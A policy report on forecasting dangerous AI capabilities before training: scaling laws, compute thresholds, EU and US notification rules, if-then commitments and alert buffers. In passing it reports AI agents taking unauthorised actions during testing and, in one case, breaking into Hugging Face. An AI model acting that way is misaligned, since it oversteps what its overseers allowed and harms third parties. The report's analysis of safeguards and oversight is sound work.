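# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities before training, and how far regulators can plan on the forecasts

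## Why safeguards have to be planned before a model exists

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating, before a developer trains an AI model, whether it will be capable of serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers and governments want these estimates because some safety duties apply only to models with certain abilities, and nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Several of the protections take longer to build than the model does, so work on them has to start before test results are available.

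### How a model is made and measured

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. Before the run, the developer reserves chips in data centres, settles the model's size and design, and gathers data. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word across a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, writes software or declines certain requests. It includes reinforcement learning, in which successful answers or actions receive a reward. After post-training, the developer tests the model and decides whether to release it.

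Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can calculate it before training because it is the product of quantities the developer chooses. For example, a run on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Engineers track pre-training through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss on each fragment of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The reported loss is the average over a large sample. Loss falls regularly enough as training compute grows that researchers fit formulas to it. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict loss, or sometimes test scores, from the size of the model,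 the amount of data or the amount of compute.

Regulators are concerned with downstream capability, meaning performance on tasks that people care about, because a low loss does not itself harm anyone. Developers usually measure this capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Benchmark scores are only loosely related to loss, and some abilities are emergent, meaning they are near zero in smaller models and sharply higher in larger ones.

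A benchmark score also depends on how well the testers handle elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. They can use prompts, software tools, further training or extra inference compute, which is computation spent when someone uses the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw on one cybersecurity benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, so some forecasting is still needed even after a trained model has been tested.

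### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Rules for AI developers need a trigger, and there are two main candidates. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and requires developers who reach it to notify the authorities. The imaginary run above would use about thirty times that much compute, and its developer would know this when it reserved the chips.

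A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards. The threshold is closely tied to the danger itself, but a developer can't check whether a model has reached it until the model exists.

The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take roughly 1.3 × 10^24 in two years, far below the EU line. The estimate concerns general language performance, and dangerous abilities may follow a different curve, but the direction is hard to dispute. Barnett and Thiergart add that better post-training can produce dangerous abilities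 with no increase in total compute. A compute threshold is therefore best treated as an early, easy-to-check sign of which runs deserve attention, and it becomes less informative over time unless someone revises it.

### The timing problem

Lead time is the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having it in place. The table below shows an invented development calendar and the latest month in which work on each safeguard could begin. Month 0 is when the developer commits the compute. The lead times for weight security come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Those for misuse filters (software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content) and for public agencies are also invented.

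| Month | Model development | Latest start for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| −57 | | Weight security against the most capable states (five years, needed by month 3) |
| −9 | | First weight-security measures (one year, needed by month 3) |
| −6 | | Preparation of public agencies (18 months, needed by month 12) |
| 0 | Developer allocates compute | |
| 3 | Pre-training begins | |
| 6 | | Misuse filters (six months, needed by month 12) |
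| 7 | Post-training begins | |
| 10 | Testing of the finished model begins | |
| 12 | Release | |

By month 10, when the developer first learns what the finished model can do, every starting date has passed. Different durations would change these dates, but the developer could safely wait for the results before starting on filters only if they took less than two months to build.

Developers need to secure a model's weights first because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist and retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, therefore want protection against theft from the start of a model's development. Refusal training can wait until post-training, they write, but developers should plan it using a capability forecast made before pre-training. They also recommend testing partly trained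 models, which can show that the forecast was too low but misses any capabilities that post-training and better tools will add.

RAND offered the five-year figure as an illustration and did not derive it from a model. It interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and graded defences on a scale of five levels. Most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access, looked feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority. Those steps help against criminals and disgruntled employees, the adversaries level 3 is meant to stop. Level 5 is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that level impossible to reach at the time and wrote that the necessary measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)".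 Some of the experts thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

A later engineering effort arrives at a similar date. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft deals mainly with the measures that take longest to put in place: buildings constructed like those that hold classified intelligence, networks with no outside connection, vetted staff, and chips with security features that manufacturers need years to develop. They argue that none of these can be added at short notice. Their estimate is not fully independent of RAND's, since the task force adopted RAND's levels and consulted some of the same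 people, but the physical work involved makes an estimate in years plausible. Most leading developers also started well below level 5. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, gave a personal estimate that they were somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

Other safeguards take less time to put in place, and in 2026 companies paused work to make that time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several weeks, after their models took unauthorised actions. Anthropic used its pauses to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI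 also slowed development of its Astra model when internal tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI committed to holding back until it had the right safeguards.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training itself by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company can install monitoring software in a pause of that length, but building a shielded data centre would require a pause of years, which no developer has offered.

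Waiting until release to put safeguards in place is also unsafe, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Being caught unprepared can also add to the pressure on companies to break their own safety limits. Many have made if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director of the testing organisation METR, valued these commitments as a roadmap that gets security staff hired early. Painter also thought it quite likely that developers would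 feel pressure to break their own limits because a competitor was doing so, and attributed part of that pressure to dangerous abilities arriving before the safeguards were ready.

### Three different forecasts

People who argue about whether AI is predictable often treat three questions as one: how much compute a planned training run will use, what that model will be able to do, and when a model from any developer will cross a given capability threshold.

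The amount of compute depends largely on the developer's plans. Companies do cancel runs, extend them or add more post-training than they intended, but a forecast of compute made when the chips are reserved should be close. The difficulty for an outside regulator is obtaining the plans.

Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder, and experts disagree about how well it can be done. Caputo and colleagues hold that scaling laws allow "reasonable predictions" of a model's eventual capabilities from its compute, data and design, even before pre-training. They make exceptions for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for reasoning models, which gain ability by using more inference compute. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests on today's models can reliably predict the specific capabilities of future ones. In particular, they doubt that a milder, detectable version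 of a dangerous ability must appear first, since one improvement could produce both at once. The two sides disagree partly because they want to predict different things. General performance is easier to predict than a specific skill, but capability thresholds are mostly written in terms of specific skills.

A forecast of when some model will cross the threshold has to account for every developer, including those whose plans are secret, and for improvements in method that nobody has made yet. But it does not have to identify the model, so a forecaster could be right that one will cross the threshold by 2028 without knowing whose. Similarly, a regulator could know a training run's compute to within a few per cent and still not know whether the resulting model will help a novice build a weapon.

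Different safeguards depend on different forecasts. Misuse filters have to fit a particular model, so their builders need to know what that model will do. A secure data centre takes so long to build that it will protect models nobody has designed yet, so its funders need to know when dangerous capabilities will arrive, as do public agencies. The fairest way to check either kind of forecast is a back-test, in which researchers fit a method on older data only and compare its predictions with what came later.

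### What a wrong forecast costs

A forecast can fail in two directions. A false alarm leads people to build safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and a miss leaves them without safeguards they need. The two errors seldom cost the same, so the most likely outcome is a poor guide to action. A simple rule takes account of the difference:

Prepare now if p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model crosses the threshold, H is the harm that the safeguard would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of preparing. An ineffective safeguard therefore has a small H, even when the danger is large. Preparing breaks even when p equals C/H.

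Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing safeguards costs $200 million and would avoid $5 billion of harm if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of crossing is above 4%. If forecasters put that chance at 10%, the expected harm avoided is $500 million, so preparation is worth its price even though they think it 90% likely to prove unnecessary. A false alarm would waste $200 million, while a miss would cost $4.8 billion more than being ready. Any estimate from 5% to 95% leads to the same decision, so forecasters need to be precise only when the probability is close to 4%.

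The rule applies when the lead time is longer than the time left. If a safeguard takes six weeks and the model is a year away, it is usually better to wait for more evidence. There is also a middle course, which Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends for weight security, of developing the tools early and deploying them only if the need arises. If the chance of crossing is 3%, full preparation fails the test because its $200 million cost exceeds the expected loss of $150 million. But if spending $40 million now on the slow parts allows the remaining $160 million to be added in time once tests show a crossing, the expected cost falls to about $45 million, which easily passes.

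Real values for H and C are much harder to find. Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating the likelihood and severity of harm where the data allow, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, but they accept that the severity of losing control of an AI system may be impossible to quantify usefully. They also describe an alternative in which a regulator requires certain safeguards, such as protection against weight theft, whatever the cost. C may also be higher than expected. Painter relates a worry that a company of 30 people might have to halt its research and put its entire staff on security.

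A developer and a regulator can agree on the numbers, apply the rule and still reach opposite answers. Nevo observes that AI companies bear only a fraction of the damage a compromised system could do. If the developer in the example would suffer a tenth of the $5 billion, its expected benefit from preparing at a 10% chance of crossing is $50 million, well below the $200 million cost. The developer would decline to prepare, but a regulator using the same forecast would want it to.

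## What developers must report before training

The EU AI Act requires developers to tell a regulator about a very large model before they start training it. They must forecast how much compute the model will use, and may also forecast its abilities. In the United States, a presidential order required similar reports for about fifteen months, until it ended in January 2025. The main state laws passed since then apply mostly to models that already exist.

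### The EU notification

The Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate it, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

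The Act pairs this capability threshold with a compute threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

Article 52(1), in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition makes developers responsible for forecasting whether a model will meet the requirement. Recital 112, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, says they can know this before training ends because training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

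The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a procedure. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The steps are:

1. Before the large pre-training run, the developer estimates all the compute that the model's training will use. Smaller experimental runs may come earlier.
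2. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate falls short, the developer keeps track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notifies the Commission if the total passes the line or is going to.

The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission does not ask every developer for a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

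### Calculating the compute

For many language models, the guidelines offer a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

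Suppose a developer plans a model with 300 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP

Within two weeks, the developer would report 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and name the formula, because the figure is more than twice the threshold.

The guidelines also let developers estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Training the same model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of it, would take about 68 days. A developer who has booked the chips can therefore check one method against the other.

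The formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If the model in the example used 30 billion of its 300 billion parameters for each token, the training compute would be closer to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would not have to give notice.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. In the example, the true figure would be between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would exceed the 10^25 threshold in either case. The margin matters more for a developer who expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because a 30% error could put the true total at 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This is why the Commission also wants developers to keep counting compute during training.

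Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training as well as pre-training. If a developer uses another model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety tests don't count, and neither do failed experiments that only taught the engineers something.

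The exclusion for distillation looks more troublesome. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The compute used to train the more capable model does not count towards the new model's total, so the new model can gain some of the same abilities while staying well under 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but it would first have to find out about the model.

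### Forecasts as evidence

In the EU, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold can argue, in the same notification, that the model will not be among the most advanced. Under paragraph 35 of the guidelines, the developer should give what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including benchmark results it has forecast, for example from scaling analyses. A scaling analysis fits a trend to the results of smaller training runs and extends it to the planned run.

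The Commission strongly advises developers to add other details that affect capability: the model's architecture and number of parameters, the amount of training data and how the developer selected it, the training techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use. Under paragraph 39, the Commission then weighs the forecast or achieved scores together with the training compute, including how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

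The developer in this example might forecast that its model will score 55% on a test of scientific reasoning where the best existing models score 90% (both scores are invented). The compute is only 2.3 times the threshold, which would help the argument. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would find it much harder to persuade anyone with the same forecast.

The Commission compares a contested model with "the most advanced models" at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore become easier to exempt over time. That is reasonable if the aim is to regulate the leading models, but a model that has fallen behind them may still be able to help someone build a weapon.

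Only a developer who wants to avoid the classification has a reason to send the Commission a forecast under these paragraphs, and that developer benefits if the forecast is low. It could lower the forecast by choosing an unusually difficult benchmark or by assuming little improvement from post-training. A developer who accepts the classification only has to send the compute and the method. So the Commission may receive capability forecasts for the models that developers expect to be weak, and none for the models most likely to be dangerous.

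The guidelines limit what a developer can gain from an optimistic argument. A developer can't avoid classification by promising safeguards, since a dangerous model with good filters still poses the risk that the filters are meant to control. Its duties also continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision. A finished model that scored 85% instead of the predicted 55% would presumably count as a substantial change.

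None of this tests the forecasting method itself. Scaling analyses predict some benchmarks much better than others. The guidelines set an error margin of 30% for compute estimates but no accuracy standard for scaling analyses. The developer bears the burden of proof, but the Commission still has to judge whether a curve fitted to small models is good evidence about a large one.

### Who has to notify, and what happens if they don't

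These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the two-week deadline.

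If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The duty applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers would therefore seem not to have to give notice. The gap matters because an unreleased model can be stolen, and it can cause harm during testing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

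### The American record

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The table compares their pre-training requirements.

| Rule | Due before training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Estimate of compute and the method used | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports on planned training and its security | Revoked in January 2025 |
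| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Quarterly notice of runs planned for the next six months | Never made final |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Security measures, a means of shutdown and a written safety protocol | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No notice of individual runs | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | No notice of individual runs | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

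In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with possible military uses. The reports had to cover planned training, the protection of the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a smaller specialised model could be dangerous.

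In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report each quarter whether they planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months. The department would then follow up with questions. The government would have heard about most runs three to six months before they began, provided the company had planned that far ahead. That would have given regulators more lead time than the European notice, which can arrive as late as the start of pre-training. But the proposal depended on the order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

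California's SB 1047 would have required developers to make preparations as well as reports. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a protocol explaining how the developer would test the model and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general. These duties would have applied whether or not the model was predicted to be dangerous, so a mistaken forecast of its abilities could not have exempted the developer.

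Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a better reason to add other triggers than to drop this one.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the preparations required before training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours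 if people are in imminent danger. The law covers companies that have begun a large training run, and it counts the compute they intend to use, so a company has to forecast its own compute to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to send that forecast to anyone.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended later. The amended version closely follows SB 53. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers. As with SB 53, officials would learn a good deal about a company's procedures but little about its next model.

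### Federal bills

Congress has considered several bills that would replace or add to these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, another member introduced a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

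The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That list does not include notice of planned training. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September.

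House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There was still no new federal AI law at the start of December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but President Trump could veto what they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects him to do so (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

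### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

At the end of November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models that companies release. Amodei now wants companies to complete an assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and each time they start using one internally. Companies would also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.

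Government agencies or licensed testers would check each frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Stanton reported that the government could block internal training and use as well as public releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The remaining principles would place outside evaluators inside companies with roughly an employee's access, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and moderate the pace of the whole industry. One limit on self-improvement might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

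These measures depend on forecasts to very different degrees. The waiting period starts after training, when testers can measure how capable the model is. A risk assessment at the start of training has to be a forecast, because there is no model to assess yet. A decision to block a run before it starts also has to rest on a forecast, and an error there does much more harm than an error in a notification. If officials overestimate the danger, they stop a harmless project, and nobody will observe what the model would have done. A government with this power would need good evidence about how reliable capability forecasts are. Without it, the government would have to let training start and step in if tests on the partly trained model gave worrying results.

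Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. That freedom matters a great deal while SB 53 is one of the few binding American laws on frontier models. Safety advocates criticized an earlier bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

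David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, but businesses that build many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that smaller models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

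The strength of the objection depends on the law's compute threshold. Sacks had already complained in October that Anthropic's earlier draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and predicted that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports part of this. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent (an assumed price), 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more will be able to as chips improve. Most of them couldn't afford 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million.

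Sacks's complaint is less convincing if it extends to notification. A company about to spend $14 million on a training run has already worked out how much compute it is buying, and sending that figure to a regulator costs almost nothing. Audits and resident evaluators are expensive, but a law could require them only of the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to do.

### What a notification tells a regulator

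A European notification identifies the developer, the size of the planned run and roughly when training will happen. In the invented calendar used earlier, the Commission would probably hear about the run between months 0 and 3, leaving it nine to twelve months before release. This is enough time to arrange tests and question the developer about security, but not enough for a public agency that needs 18 months to prepare.

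Regulators can learn very little about a model's capability from the notification. The figure of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP fits both a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens and one with 100 billion parameters trained on 39 trillion. A developer might also remove research on dangerous viruses from the training data, or add more of it, without changing the total. And as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model.

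Developers could tell regulators more before a model is finished. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, are already asked to estimate when their models will reach certain risk levels. The Commission's list for developers who contest their classification would be a good start if it applied to every developer above the threshold. Each would forecast its model's scores on the same few benchmarks, give a range as well as a best guess, and explain the method. The Commission could then compare the forecasts with the results and learn whose methods are reliable.

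During training, developers could add test results from partly trained models, which Caputo and colleagues recommend collecting anyway, and report when a model is more capable than forecast. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, already encourages informal cooperation during training. Amodei's evaluators could see the results inside the company instead of relying on its summary.

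Companies have reasons to resist. A model's architecture and training data are valuable secrets, and a regulator that collects them from every leading developer becomes an attractive target for spies. The Commission is legally required to keep such information confidential, but a skilled attacker could still steal it. Written forecasts also carry a legal risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with AI legislation. If a company predicted a dangerous ability in writing and then failed to prepare for it, the forecast would be strong evidence against it in court, so its lawyers may well prefer a vague one.

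## If-then commitments and the forecasts they depend on

Several leading developers have written rules for themselves that are triggered by a model's capabilities rather than by training compute, as the EU's notification duty is. Under these if-then commitments, if a model has capability X, the company will delay development or release until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

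### From a threat to a deadline

Karnofsky's main example is the threat that a model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it for mass murder, but anyone could consult a model. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

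The ideal test, which nobody can run safely, would give people like this basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Testers can instead set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is far easier than helping someone make a weapon. A model that does badly on them would probably make a poor adviser on weapons, but doing well doesn't show that a model would make a good one.

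If a model crosses the threshold, the commitment allows the developer to release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting the dangerous advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

The release safeguard has to work by release, but the storage safeguard has to work as soon as the weights exist. A developer who waits for the test result before starting on security has therefore already broken the storage part of the promise. Karnofsky proposes planning backwards from a forecast. If a company expects the capability in N years, it gives its security and safeguards teams enough people and money to finish by then. If the teams are going to be late, the company probably has to pause development once its existing models show warning signs.

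Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would appeal both to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and to people who doubt they will ever arrive, since the two groups can agree on what should happen if they do. This works well for a safeguard that takes six weeks to build, but badly for weight security that takes five years, because the two groups will disagree about whether to start now, which is the argument about forecasts that the commitment was meant to avoid. Karnofsky partly addresses this by pointing out that many threats call for the same protection of the weights, so a company can know that it will need strong security without knowing which dangerous capability will come first.

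### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Developers can gain time by setting an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that gives warning before a model reaches it. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to these levels. It sets alert thresholds to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan.

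The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer waits between tests. If the measured ability doubles every d months and tests are g months apart, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) from one test to the next. So the developer needs:

Alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ 2^(g/d)

Suppose the tests are six months apart. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests, so the developer must set the alert at the capability threshold divided by 2.8. If ability doubles every two months, it grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8, and the developer must set the alert at one-eighth of the threshold.

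METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a threshold that suits this arithmetic. A model crosses it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The alert would be set at challenges that take the expert about 2 hours 50 minutes if the doubling time were four months, or one hour if it were two months.

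Even this buffer leaves no time to build a safeguard, because a model that scores just under the alert at one test could reach the capability threshold by the next. If a safeguard takes L months to build, the developer has to replace g in the formula with g + L. The table applies this to the eight-hour threshold, with tests six months apart.

| Ability doubles every | Alert if safeguards are ready | Alert if safeguards take six months |
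|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 hours 45 minutes (÷ 1.7) | 2 hours 50 minutes (÷ 2.8) |
| 4 months | 2 hours 50 minutes (÷ 2.8) | 1 hour (÷ 8) |
| 2 months | 1 hour (÷ 8) | 7.5 minutes (÷ 64) |

An alert set at seven and a half minutes is not much use as an alarm, and a developer who needs one that low should already be building the safeguard. Weak elicitation requires a further margin. If better tools would double the measured ability, the developer has to halve the alert level again. But a large buffer can also make the alarm go off too early. If progress slows to one doubling every eight months, an alarm with a buffer of 8 goes off two years before a model reaches the threshold.

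The formula assumes that the recent trend will hold until the next test, so it already contains a forecast. It also works only for measures that can double, such as task length. A score of 60% on a multiple-choice exam cannot double, so a developer who relies on such exams has to judge how many points the next model will gain.

Companies have been reluctant to commit to a numerical buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a fixed 6× buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Google has committed to consider testing more often, or moving its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress makes its buffer inadequate. This commitment is sensible, but outsiders can't check it unless they know where the thresholds are and what rate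 of progress Google assumes.

Google also keeps considerable discretion after an alert. It may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which ones will be appropriate. That is too late for safeguards that take a long time to prepare. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold as part of its response. Sometimes this will be right, since the first threshold may have been too cautious, but a company in a hurry also has an incentive to reach that judgment.

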